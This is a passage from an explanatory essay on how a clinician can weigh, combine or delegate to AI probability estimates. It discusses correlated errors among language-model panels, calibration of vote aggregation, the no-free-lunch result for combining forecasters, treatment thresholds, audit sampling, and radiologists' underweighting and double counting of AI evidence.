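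The most general solution is to condition on both reports together. The blog post gives an example in which you defer to both the chance of rain and your own credence tomorrow. Suppose the chance is 0.8. If you will be certain tomorrow because you have seen the rain, that certainty overrides the chance. If your credence tomorrow will still be 0.6 because you haven't looked outside, the chance overrides your credence. No single formula covers every disagreement between the two.

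### The demands of conditioning on every report

Conditioning on the pair of reports requires a credence for every possible pair. Two AIs that report to two decimal places can produce 10,201 pairs, and five can produce more than ten billion combinations. Even if the doctor sorts each AI's reports into five bands, five AIs can produce 3,125 combinations, and few hospitals have enough patients to estimate a rate for each.

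Roussos argues that no real person could carry out this procedure and that failing to do so isn't irrational. A Bayesian could reply that people catch balls without doing trigonometry, so they might respond correctly to experts without calculating. Roussos thinks this reply may work for a theory that only describes rational belief but doesn't help a policymaker who has to work out what to believe. He therefore defends deference as a simple procedure for people with limited time and knowledge. They may know that an expert is imperfect without knowing how to correct the expert's figures, and they can still expect to do better with those figures than with their own.

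But Roussos concedes that his procedure doesn't resolve disagreements. If the doctor defers first to an AI that reports 0.30 and then to one that reports 0.55, she ends up at 0.55, or at 0.30 if she reverses the order. The procedure helps only when the reports are compatible, for example if one expert says that a probability is above 0.5 and another that it is below 0.6.

Weatherson's *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021) defends conditioning and rejects pooling, even as an approximation. In his examples, Carmen has 50 marbles, half of them white, and secretly marks one. She puts it in a jar with nine others and shows the jar to an expert. The expert's credence that the marked marble is white is the share of white marbles in the jar. Carmen then replaces some or all of the other nine and shows the jar to a second expert. Anyone who hears the two credences can work out how many white marbles each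 expert saw, then use ordinary conditioning to find the probability that the marked marble is white.

In another version, one expert sees a jar of 20 marbles, and the other sees it after Carmen has removed ten unmarked ones. The second expert is better informed, but the listener doesn't know which expert that is. If the two experts report 0.6 and 0.8, the right credence depends on how their evidence is related:

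| Relation between the experts' evidence | Credence |
|---|---|
| Independent given the marked marble's colour | 0.86 |
| About half shared | About 0.78 |
| One is better informed, but you don't know which | 0.80 |

Averaging the log-odds would give 0.71 in every row. The 0.78 comes from Weatherson's shortcut for partly shared evidence, a weighted average of 0.71 and the 0.86 from multiplying odds. The weight on the 0.86 is the share of the evidence that is independent. So his shortcut still uses pooling, and his argument is strongest against pooling that ignores how the experts' evidence is related.

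The shortcut stays close to the exact answers in Weatherson's examples, but those have only two experts, a base rate of one half and a known overlap. He says the number of facts needed to describe the overlap roughly doubles with each extra expert, and he offers no shortcut for larger groups. When one expert is better informed, he advises following whoever has the clearly stronger view. This assumes that experts hold strong views only when they have strong evidence. A doctor who applied this advice to AIs might end up following the most overconfident one.

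### How many independent opinions a panel contains

For a panel of AIs, a rough measure of overlap needs only one number. Suppose n estimates have errors with the same variance, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The average of the estimates then varies as much as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits this effective number to Kish (1965) and notes the equal-variance condition. At a correlation of 0.6, five models count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Twenty models count as 1.6, and a panel of any size counts as at most 1.67.

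The overlap can change a credence a lot. Suppose five calibrated and equally accurate AIs all report 0.80, and the base rate is one half. If the doctor treats them as independent and multiplies their odds, she gets 0.999. But if their log-odds follow a joint normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.6 both among ill patients and among healthy ones, she should multiply their average log-odds by the effective number, which gives 0.88.

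The effective number doesn't account for errors that are the same for every patient. If all five AIs overestimate by ten points, their average is also ten points too high. Correlation doesn't reflect these errors either, because it measures how each AI's errors vary around that AI's own average error.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. For another 349 models on a different set of questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers seem plausible to almost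 everyone.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A hospital would naturally choose the most accurate models for its panel, but those models are more likely to make the same mistakes. Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, models less accurate than the marker scored too high, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

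Several papers from 2026 calculate the effective number for panels of "judges", which are language models that label items or grade answers. They include *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), whose judges checked product labels for online shops. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures error correlations for probability forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 questions. In the table, the correlation of 0.21 and the effective number of 1.2 follow from the formula:

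| Panel | Members | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Choosing models from different families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

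*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares its 0.77 correlation among models with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical among human forecasters. Some of the correlation among the models may be unavoidable, because even forecasters with separate evidence tend to miss in the same direction when something improbable happens. The comparison is therefore fair only if the humans' questions were about as unpredictable as the models'.

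A panel can still do better than any of its members, as the *SynthAVE* panel did. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select that answer. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaging seven models' football forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average member's.

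### Choosing models that make different mistakes

Because of these correlations, adding a less accurate AI to a panel can help more than adding a more accurate one. Suppose the doctor's first AI has a typical error of 0.10. If she adds an equally accurate AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first one's, averaging the two reduces the error variance by 5%. If she instead adds an AI with a typical error of 0.15 whose errors are uncorrelated with the first one's, and chooses the weights that minimize the variance, it falls by 31%.

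Forecasting results fit this pattern. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest model to replace in the best combination, because its errors were the least similar to the other models' errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) fitted weights to 15 models and found that those with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, but that weight was barely related to individual accuracy.

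Nine of those 15 models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined figure. This can make sense when a model's figure mostly reflects a mistake that the others share, because subtracting it removes part of the mistake. But the paper's comparison of errors covers only 94 questions, so the individual weights are probably unreliable, and a doctor shouldn't copy them.

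The AIs can also differ in the evidence they receive. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving agents separate pieces of evidence avoids herding, and recommends that researchers state how much evidence their agents share. But if the doctor gave the history to one AI and the scan to another, neither could assess how the two pieces of evidence fit together, so she would have to combine the AIs' estimates herself.

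### Are votes calibrated?

The share of yes votes is a simple way to turn several AIs' yes-or-no verdicts into a probability, but it can be too low or too high. Suppose five AIs are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the base rate of pneumonia is one half. If four of the five say pneumonia, the vote share is 80%, but the probability of pneumonia is 93%. If all five say pneumonia, theמvote share is 100% and the probability is 98.6%.

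In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove that in very large crowds with independent errors, the vote share can be calibrated only if the voters' average accuracy approaches 100%. For example, if 1,000 AIs with independent errors are each right 70% of the time, the correct answer will get about 70% of the votes, but the majority will almost always be right.

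They also tested the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how often each voter errs from the pattern of agreement among voters and weights the votes accordingly. It assumes that the votes are independent given the true answer. Majority voting tended to be underconfident and Dawid–Skene overconfident. On 39 datasets with human voters, the average calibration errors were 0.12 for majority voting and 0.14 for Dawid–Skene. For a crowd of language models, the paper gives 0.09 and 0.17 in its main comparison but 0.015 and 0.089 elsewhere, so the order of the two methods seems more reliable than the exact figures.

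Shared errors probably explain some of the overconfidence, because a method that assumes independence counts a repeated mistake as new evidence. For the language models, temperature scaling of the combined probability reduced the Dawid–Skene error from 0.17 to 0.12. Singer and colleagues reduced it to 0.07 by first averaging the Dawid–Skene probabilities with the vote shares, so that the two opposite faults partly cancelled. For majority voting, temperature scaling alone worked better. Singer and colleagues tested language models on only two sets of questions, and ten of the eleven models were small or came from the same few open families, so a hospital would need to check its own panel.

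### Testing for shared errors

Suppose two AIs each diagnose the same 1,000 patients and are each wrong about 100 of them. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong about 10 patients. If both are wrong about 60, the correlation between their errors is 0.56, and together they count as 1.3 independent AIs. They agree about 920 patients and are wrong about 60 of those, or 6.5%. Independent AIs would agree about 820 patients and be wrong about 10 of those, or 1.2%.

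If the AIs report probabilities, the hospital should measure the correlation between their log-odds separately for ill and healthy patients, because any two good indicators of the disease will be correlated across all patients.

Two papers test more strictly whether models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. It compares this count with a baseline from the other models' answers, which allows for wrong answers that attract most models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a baseline that shuffles the questions but keeps how often each model picks each wrong option. On 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident mistakes. One comparison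 had only 12 shared wrong answers, and the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

Such baselines help to show whether two models are unusually alike. The doctor only needs to know how often the AIs are wrong when they agree, whatever the reason for the shared mistake. If a blurred scan misleads both AIs, their agreement is no stronger evidence than if they had learned the same mistake in training.

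### When the AIs disagree

The two AIs in the example disagree about 80 patients, and each is right in 40 of those cases. If their errors are equally common among ill and healthy patients, and the base rate is one half, their conflicting verdicts cancel out. If the patient's history is also independent of the AIs' errors, the doctor should return to the 0.80 that the history supports, even though each AI is right 90% of the time overall.

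Before doing so, she should find out why they differ, starting with what evidence each AI saw. If their evidence differs, she can treat the two AIs' figures as she would treat her own and one AI's. In that case, Information Deference applies if one AI has seen everything the other has. If they had the same evidence, she can repeat the question to see whether the gap is random variation. If a gap remains, she can average the log-odds of their corrected figures.

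She could also show each AI the other's answer, but she should write down the original figures first, because the revised ones will no longer be separate opinions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models, but not in groups of copies of one model. Weatherson considers the biggest open question in this area to be how to respond to experts who know each other's credences and still disagree.

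Asking another AI will rarely settle the matter. At a correlation of 0.6, adding a sixth model raises the panel's effective number of independent opinions only from 1.47 to 1.50. The doctor would usually learn more from a blood test, or from a colleague who examines the patient, because either can provide evidence that none of the AIs had.

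## When to adopt the AI's number outright or hand over the decision

A doctor's own opinion may one day add almost nothing to the estimate of a single very good AI, just as a sixth AI may add almost nothing to a panel of five. Whether partial deference then becomes full replacement depends on how much more accurate the AI is than the doctor and how much they make the same mistakes.

### The best weight on your own estimate

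Suppose the doctor and an AI each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital. She says 10 and the AI says 6. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero whatever the true number is. Her errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*, the AI's have a typical size of *a*, and the correlation between them is *r*. If she gives her own estimate a weight of *w* and the AI's a weight of 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

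$$w^2 s^2 + (1-w)^2 a^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r a s$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

$$w = \frac{a^2 - r a s}{a^2 + s^2 - 2 r a s}$$

With *a* = 1 and *s* = 2, so that her typical error is twice the AI's, the results are:

| Correlation | Weight on her estimate | Combined estimate (days) | Typical error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.89 |
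| 0.5 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 5.3 | 0.96 |

The doctor knows that her estimate and the AI's differ by four days, but not how much of that gap is due to the AI's error. The weight on her own estimate is the share of the gap she should expect to be due to the AI's error, which is a fifth if their errors are unrelated.

The weight is zero when *r* = *a*/*s*. This happens, for example, if her estimate is the AI's estimate plus unrelated noise, as it might be if both work from the same chart and she reads it less carefully. The gap between the two estimates is then entirely her noise, so it carries no information about the AI's error.

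The same reasoning can give her estimate a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.7, whenever the AI is a day too high, she is on average 1.4 days too high. Perhaps both make too much of a high fever, and she does so more than the AI. If her estimate is above the AI's, then the AI's is probably too high, and the best estimate is below both. A weight of −0.18 reduces the error variance by 7% if the correlation really is 0.7, but increases it by 10% if the correlation is 0.5, so she should use zero unless she has a long record.

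She can't apply the formula directly to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.30. Calibrated probabilities aren't unbiased in this sense, because an imperfect forecaster's reports for patients who turn out to be ill average less than 1. A weight of 0.2 would give her 0.40, but if the two probabilities rest on separate evidence, the right answer is 0.63. Her probability can also deserve no weight of its own, though, if it is a noisier version of the AI's.

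### Outweighed, already counted or excluded

If a doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's, her weight shrinks as the AI improves but never reaches zero. If the AI's typical error falls from 1 day to 0.5 and then to 0.2, while hers stays at 2, her weight falls from 0.20 to 0.06 and then to 0.01. The benefit of including her estimate falls much faster. When the AI's typical error is 1 day, her estimate reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.80, but when the AI's error is 0.5, it reduces the variance only from 0.25 to 0.235. That is about a fourteenth of the original benefit, so her estimate may not be worth the time it takes even while its weight is well above zero.

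If the errors are correlated, the weight on the doctor's estimate can reach zero. With the correlation fixed at 0.25, this happens when the AI's typical error falls to 0.5 days. But the correlation may also change as the AI improves. An AI that improves by reading the doctor's notes will probably share more of her mistakes, while one that improves by using a new blood test may share fewer.

Preemption reaches a similar result for a different reason. A doctor who preempts excludes her own reasons because the AI is an authority, whereas a doctor who gives her own estimate zero weight still counts her reasons but finds that the AI's estimate already reflects them. The second doctor should therefore give weight to new evidence that the AI lacks as soon as she gets it. Suppose she learns that the patient can't go home until the hospital finds him a flat without stairs. This alone suggests a stay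 of 11 days, with a typical error of 2 days that is unrelated to the errors in her original estimate and the AI's. She should move from the AI's estimate of 6 days to 7, although her original estimate of 10 still has no weight.

Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption would also allow this. The two views still differ about evidence the AI has already considered. If the record shows that the correlation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, the doctor's reading of the same chart should get a weight of 0.11, even though she has no new facts.

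### Three ways to divide the work

The doctor and the AI can work together in three main ways. They can combine their figures for every patient. They can delegate case by case, using a system that sends each patient to either her or the AI. Or she can hand over a whole class of decisions in advance, such as whether to scan patients with a mild cough, and check only a sample of them.

Handing a decision to the AI requires less than adopting its number. If the AI reports 0.6 when the true figure is 0.9, a doctor shouldn't believe the 0.6, but if her threshold for treatment is 0.5, she can still let the AI decide, because both figures lead to treatment. She only needs to expect that, for the decisions in question, using the AI's probabilities will lead to results at least as good as using her own. This is the condition behind Total Trust, restricted to those decisions.

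Dorst and colleagues also show that if she plans to switch to an AI's probabilities when this condition fails, a bookmaker can be certain to profit from her. He would offer her one set of bets before the switch and another after it, and she would accept both even though she could decline. For example, a doctor with a credence of 0.80 in pneumonia would pay $78 for a ticket that returns $100 if the patient has it. If she then let the AI decide, and the AI's reports never exceeded 0.55, it would sell the ticket for $56. She would lose $22 whether or not the patient had pneumonia.

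### What combining can lose

Nalisnick and colleagues study teams in which the AI reports a probability but the person gives only a verdict. They assume the person has a calibrated probability in mind and picks a verdict at random according to it.

Suppose the AI reports 0.75 for 200 patients, and the doctor can divide them into 100 patients of whom 90% have pneumonia and 100 of whom 60% do. On this model, she says "pneumonia" for 90 of the first group and 60 of the second, and 117 of those 150 patients are ill. The best figure a system can give for all 150, using only her verdict and the AI's report, is therefore 0.78. This is correct on average, but the right figures are 0.90 for the first group and 0.60 for the second. The system can't give them because her one-word verdict doesn't show which group a patient is in.

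Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best possible combination loses the person's calibration in this way under a few conditions, mainly that the person's verdicts aren't fixed in advance and that the AI doesn't already separate the groups that the person separates. The combination does keep the AI's calibration. In a simulation where the person and the AI each sorted cases into four groups, the calibration error was zero within the AI's groups. Within the person's groups, it was 0.09 when their information overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent. The doctor can avoid most of this loss by reporting her probability instead of a verdict.

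Combining an AI's estimate with a person's verdict can also count the same evidence twice. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers proposed a method in 2021 that works out a likelihood ratio for the person's verdict from past cases and multiplies the AI's odds by it. Suppose the AI has used everything the doctor knows, and its 0.30 probability of pneumonia is the best possible estimate. If the doctor says "pneumonia" for 70% of patients who have it and 30% of those who don't, that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and the method raises the correct 0.30 to 0.50. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that when an AI makes perfect use of the shared evidence, the method always makes its estimates less accurate, unless the person's verdicts are uninformative.

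They tested this on ImageNet-16H, a set of images in 16 categories with 28,997 classifications by 145 people. For each image, they drew one of about six human labels at random and combined it with the probabilities of VGG-19, an older image classifier. They adjusted the temperature of those probabilities to make the classifier better or worse calibrated. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions, whether measured by accuracy, calibration error or the logarithmic score, though it should have if the people and the classifier had contributed independent evidence.

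The result was different for images of skin lesions, where the researchers used other AI models to simulate human experts. When the simulated expert saw only the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion, the best-calibrated image classifier gave the best combination on all three measures. When the expert saw the same image as the classifier, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination. This contrast barely changed when the researchers added random errors or a bias towards one diagnosis to the simulated experts' labels.

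Miscalibration probably helped because it happened to cancel some of the double counting, so none of this is a reason to prefer a badly calibrated AI. It is better to stop counting the evidence twice.

### What a system that assigns cases has to know

Assigning each case to either the doctor or the AI avoids both problems, because nobody has to combine their estimates. The hard part is then assigning the cases, because the system that does it must identify those where the doctor is more likely to be right than the AI.

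Such a system sorts cases into groups and estimates how often the doctor is right in each. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, if these estimates are calibrated, the system minimizes errors only if no group mixes cases where the doctor is better with cases where the AI is better. If the doctor can make finer distinctions between patients, the system may need finer groups. In the extreme case, it would contain so much information about when she is right that it would hardly need her. Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the system the AI's probability as an input, which many existing designs leave out.

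Delegation works less well when the doctor has evidence that the system assigning the cases can't see. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans that look alike, and the AI gets 80% of the cases right. The doctor gets 95% right among the 500 patients with clear histories and 55% right among the others, or 75% overall. A system that sees only the scans will send all 1,000 patients to the AI, which gets 800 right. If the system could also see which histories were clear, it would send those 500 patients to the doctor and the rest to the AI, and together they would get 875 right.

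Nalisnick and colleagues therefore think that combining suits a team better when the person has a lot of evidence that the system doesn't have access to. The doctor could also assign the cases herself, but she would have to read every history, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

No formula for combining probabilities is safe in every situation. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove this under these assumptions:

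- Two or more forecasters give probabilities for the same yes-or-no claims, and each forecaster is calibrated.
- A fixed rule turns those probabilities, and no other information, into a yes or a no.
- The aim is to get as many answers right as possible.
- The forecasters' reports can be related to one another in any way.

A rule is reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate forecaster, however the reports are related. The theorem is that, unless some forecaster reports exactly 0 or 1, a reliable rule must always side with the same forecaster and always pick the same side when that forecaster reports 0.5. Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident forecaster all break this condition, so each sometimes does worse than every forecaster it combines.

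The proof constructs a situation in which a given rule fails. For averaging, their method gives this example with 55 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | ill | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 7 | healthy | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | ill | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 3 | ill | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | healthy | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 12 | healthy | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both forecasters are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives 0.80 to 35 patients, of whom 28 are ill. If each says "ill" above 0.5 and "healthy" below it, the doctor is wrong about 9 patients and the AI about 6. Averaging their probabilities and using the same cutoff gives 10 mistakes. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the prior odds gives the same 10 mistakes, because the two sets of evidence aren't independent given the outcome.

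The choice of measure matters. On the Brier score, the average does best, at 0.075 against 0.082 for the AI and 0.124 for the doctor. Peng and colleagues point out that averaging is always reliable if the measure is squared error. The theorem therefore matters more to a doctor who wants a correct verdict than to one who wants an accurate probability.

The result shows that calibration can't guarantee that combining will succeed, not that combining usually fails. Peng and colleagues argue that methods with a guarantee rely either on independence or on data about how the forecasters' reports and the outcomes occur together. In the example, someone with records of both reports and the outcomes would make no mistakes, because they would know that every patient given 0.80 by the doctor and 0.30 by the AI was healthy, and that every patient given 0.60 and 0.20 was ill.

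The exception for reports of 0 and 1 suggests another arrangement, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. But even a calibrated report of 0.95 isn't enough to justify stepping in, because the 5% of cases where it is wrong may be exactly the ones where the two parties disagree.

### How the costs of errors set the threshold

Suppose treating an ill patient does an amount of good *B*, and treating a healthy one does an amount of harm *H*. At a probability *p* of illness, treatment is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the case when

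$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if the harm equals the benefit, and 0.2 if the benefit is four times the harm. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer described this threshold in 1975, and it is lower for severely ill patients because leaving them untreated has worse consequences.

The doctor's combined estimate of 0.63 and the AI's 0.30 lead to different decisions only if her treatment threshold lies between them. With either estimate, she would treat at a threshold of 0.20 and not treat at 0.70. If 0.63 is correct and she uses 0.30 instead, her expected loss is 39% of the benefit of treating one ill patient at a threshold of 0.40, but only 8% at 0.60.

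For pneumonia, Ebell, Merenstein and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of risk scores and multivariate models*, use a threshold of 10% for ordering a test and 40% for starting treatment. At 0.30 the doctor would order another test, and at 0.63 she would treat immediately. But only 4% of the 718 outpatients in their study had pneumonia. If she started from that base rate, the same history and scan would take her to 7%, and she would neither order a test nor treat.

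The threshold may be harder to determine than the probability. For tuberculosis of the lungs, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* reports treatment thresholds of 20–50% from studies of clinicians' intuitions, but 2–3% from calculations of harms and benefits. With a 3% threshold, a doctor would treat at a probability of either 0.30 or 0.63, so she should settle the threshold before she works out how to combine the figures. Thresholds can be stable, though. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians' treatment threshold was 62.8% before they saw a test result and 59.4% afterwards.

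### What the doctor's attention is worth

The original example allows a direct comparison of the arrangements. Its 1,000 patients divide up as follows:

| AI's report | History | Patients | Ill | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | yes | 38 | 24 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | no | 162 | 36 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 | yes | 212 | 176 | 0.83 |
| 0.55 | no | 588 | 264 | 0.45 |

Suppose the treatment threshold is 0.40 and the benefit of treating one ill patient counts as 1. If the doctor hands the decision to the AI, it treats the 800 patients whose probability it puts at 0.55, for a net benefit of 200. If she takes every patient's history and combines it with the scan, she also treats the 38 patients in the first row, and the net benefit rises to about 215.

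But she can get the same 215 by taking only 200 of the 1,000 histories. When the AI reports 0.55, the combined probability is above 0.40 with or without the history, so she can leave those 800 patients to the AI. Taking every history is worthwhile only if the burden of each one is less than about 1.5% of the benefit of treating an ill patient, but that limit rises to about 7% if she takes only the 200 that could change a decision.

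At a threshold of 0.50, the best arrangement is different because the history determines the decision for every patient, whatever the AI reports. She therefore cannot skip the history for any group of patients. Handing over the decision yields a net benefit of 80, whereas combining yields 150. At a threshold of 0.20, everyone should receive treatment, so neither her history nor the AI's scan affects the decision.

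### A procedure for choosing

The doctor could choose an arrangement for each kind of decision in this order:

1. **Set the threshold from the costs of errors.** She then works out the probabilities she might reach after adding her own evidence to each possible AI report. If none of them would cross the threshold, she can use the AI's figure as it stands.
2. **Find out whether the AI already has her evidence.** Handing over the whole class makes sense if it does, if its record at the threshold is at least as good as hers, and if past cases show that her estimate adds nothing.
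3. **If she has evidence that the AI lacks, combine.** This is the better choice when that evidence often matters and she can say how strong it is. If it matters only for certain AI reports, she can limit her attention to those.
4. **Delegate case by case if visible features show who does better.** For example, a hospital might know that the AI does badly on scans from portable machines. It needs records of both parties' answers on the same cases to establish this.
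5. **Subtract the cost of her time.** An hour spent improving the AI's estimates slightly is an hour away from other patients, and a delay may itself do harm. If two arrangements come out nearly equal, she should choose the one that takes less attention.

A hospital that can't tell which arrangement is best can run two of them for a while on randomly chosen patients.

### Sampling cases to check the choice

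After handing a class of decisions to the AI, the hospital should keep sending a random sample of them to the doctor. She records her own estimate before she sees the AI's, and the hospital finds out what happened to each patient, including those the AI left untreated.

With these records, the hospital can test whether the doctor's estimate should still get zero weight. For lengths of stay, it subtracts the AI's estimate from both the actual stay and the doctor's estimate, then fits a straight line that predicts the first difference from the second. The slope is the best weight on her estimate. With the error sizes used earlier and a true weight of zero, 100 patients would usually give a slope within about 0.11 of zero, so a rise in the true weight to 0.2 would usually show up. For probabilities, the hospital can fit log-odds weights to the outcomes instead.

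Sampling more heavily near the threshold makes better use of her time, but the hospital must correct for it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are close to the threshold, and she reviews 50 of those and 45 of the other 900. She finds 5 wrong decisions in the first group and 1 in the second. Each reviewed case represents 2 decisions in the first group and 20 in the second, so the estimated total is 30 wrong decisions, or 3%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 6 in 95, or about 6%.

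Detecting rare but serious errors takes a larger sample. If the doctor reviews 300 random cases and finds no such errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. When one such error would be a disaster, sampling is a poor safeguard, and she should keep reviewing every case where that error is possible.

The hospital should repeat the check whenever it has to start a new calibration record or doctors gain a new source of evidence. If the check shows that a doctor's estimates should get some weight again, she doesn't have to take back the decisions for the whole class of patients. She can start by combining her estimates with the AI's for the patients whose decisions her evidence could change.

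## How people use AI probabilities in experiments

All these methods assume the doctor can weight the AI's figure correctly and recognise evidence she has already counted. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether professional radiologists can do this. They first reported the experiment in July 2023, and the figures below come from their August 2026 version.

### What radiologists did with the AI's figures

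Each of the 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the AI's probabilities, the image with the patient's history, and the image with both. For each possible abnormality, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and learned that it used only the X-ray.

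To measure how the AI changes a radiologist's estimate, researchers need her probability for the same patient with and without the AI, but she may remember her earlier answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran three versions of the experiment. In one, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In another, 33 radiologists judged 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. The remaining 35 judged 50 patients without the AI and then the same 50 with it.

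The main results cover two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one around the heart. The AI ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, as measured by the chance that a patient with the abnormality gets a higher estimate than a patient without it. That chance was 0.85 for the AI and 0.88 for a formula that combined the AI's estimates with the radiologists' own, so the radiologists' estimates added some information.

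When the radiologists saw the AI's figures, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their probabilities came no closer, on average, to the verdicts of the expert panel that served as the standard. Seeing the patient's history did reduce their average gap from the panel, by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the scale. The AI also improved their performance when they had been unsure, and worsened it when they had been confident that no abnormality was present. Someone who updates correctly can't expect to do worse after getting extra evidence, so these losses suggest that the radiologists made mistakes in using the AI's probabilities.

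### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To find the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the radiologists' answers:

$$\text{log-odds with AI} = b \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio of AI's report}) + d \times \text{log-odds without AI}$$

Someone who updates correctly has *b* = *d* = 1, provided that the likelihood ratio allows for what she already knows. Here is what different weights would do to the original doctor, who has a credence of 0.80 from the history, an AI report of 0.30 and a base rate of one half:

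| Behaviour | *b* | *d* | Doctor's final credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the AI | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Copying the AI | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Treating the report as separate evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Using the radiologists' estimated weights | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

As before, the 0.63 is correct only if the AI hasn't read the history.

The radiologists and the AI assessed the same X-ray, so their evidence overlapped. Agarwal and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how strong the AI's report was as evidence, given what a radiologist had already said about the patient. They then compared a model in which radiologists allow for the overlap with one in which they treat the AI's report as independent. The second model fitted the radiologists' behaviour much better. In that model, they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own opinion nearly its full weight.

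Underweighting alone can't explain the harm. A radiologist who only gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. She can move in the wrong direction if she treats evidence she shares with the AI as independent. Suppose one patient in five has the abnormality, and a radiologist puts the probability at 0.50 after studying the X-ray. The AI usually reports 0.60 for X-rays like this one, but this time it reports 0.40. That should make her less confident, because the AI found weaker evidence of the abnormality than it usually does. But 0.40 is still twice the base rate, so she'll become more confident if she treats it as independent evidence. With the estimated weights, she moves from 0.50 to 0.56.

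In 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, treating the AI as independent would move the estimate in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's figure increased the average gap from the panel by 0.042. In another 25.1%, it would move the estimate in the right direction without overstating the evidence, and the gap fell by 0.095. In the other 52.4%, it would move the estimate in the right direction but overstate the evidence, and the gap rose by 0.032. These changes almost cancel out, which is why the AI made no difference on average.

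So simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could be a mistake. In the example, the radiologist's underweighting of the AI limits the error from her double counting. If she had given the AI's 0.40 full weight while still ignoring the overlap, she would have gone from 0.50 to 0.73. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this double counting in theory and finds that the amount of overlap and the AI's ability determine whether its help improves or worsens a person's decisions.

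The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, even though missing one could lead to a lawsuit. Agarwal and colleagues tested a rule on which a radiologist reports whichever is higher, their own estimate or the AI's. It couldn't explain the lowered estimates, and it also fitted less well.

### Assigning cases when people make these mistakes

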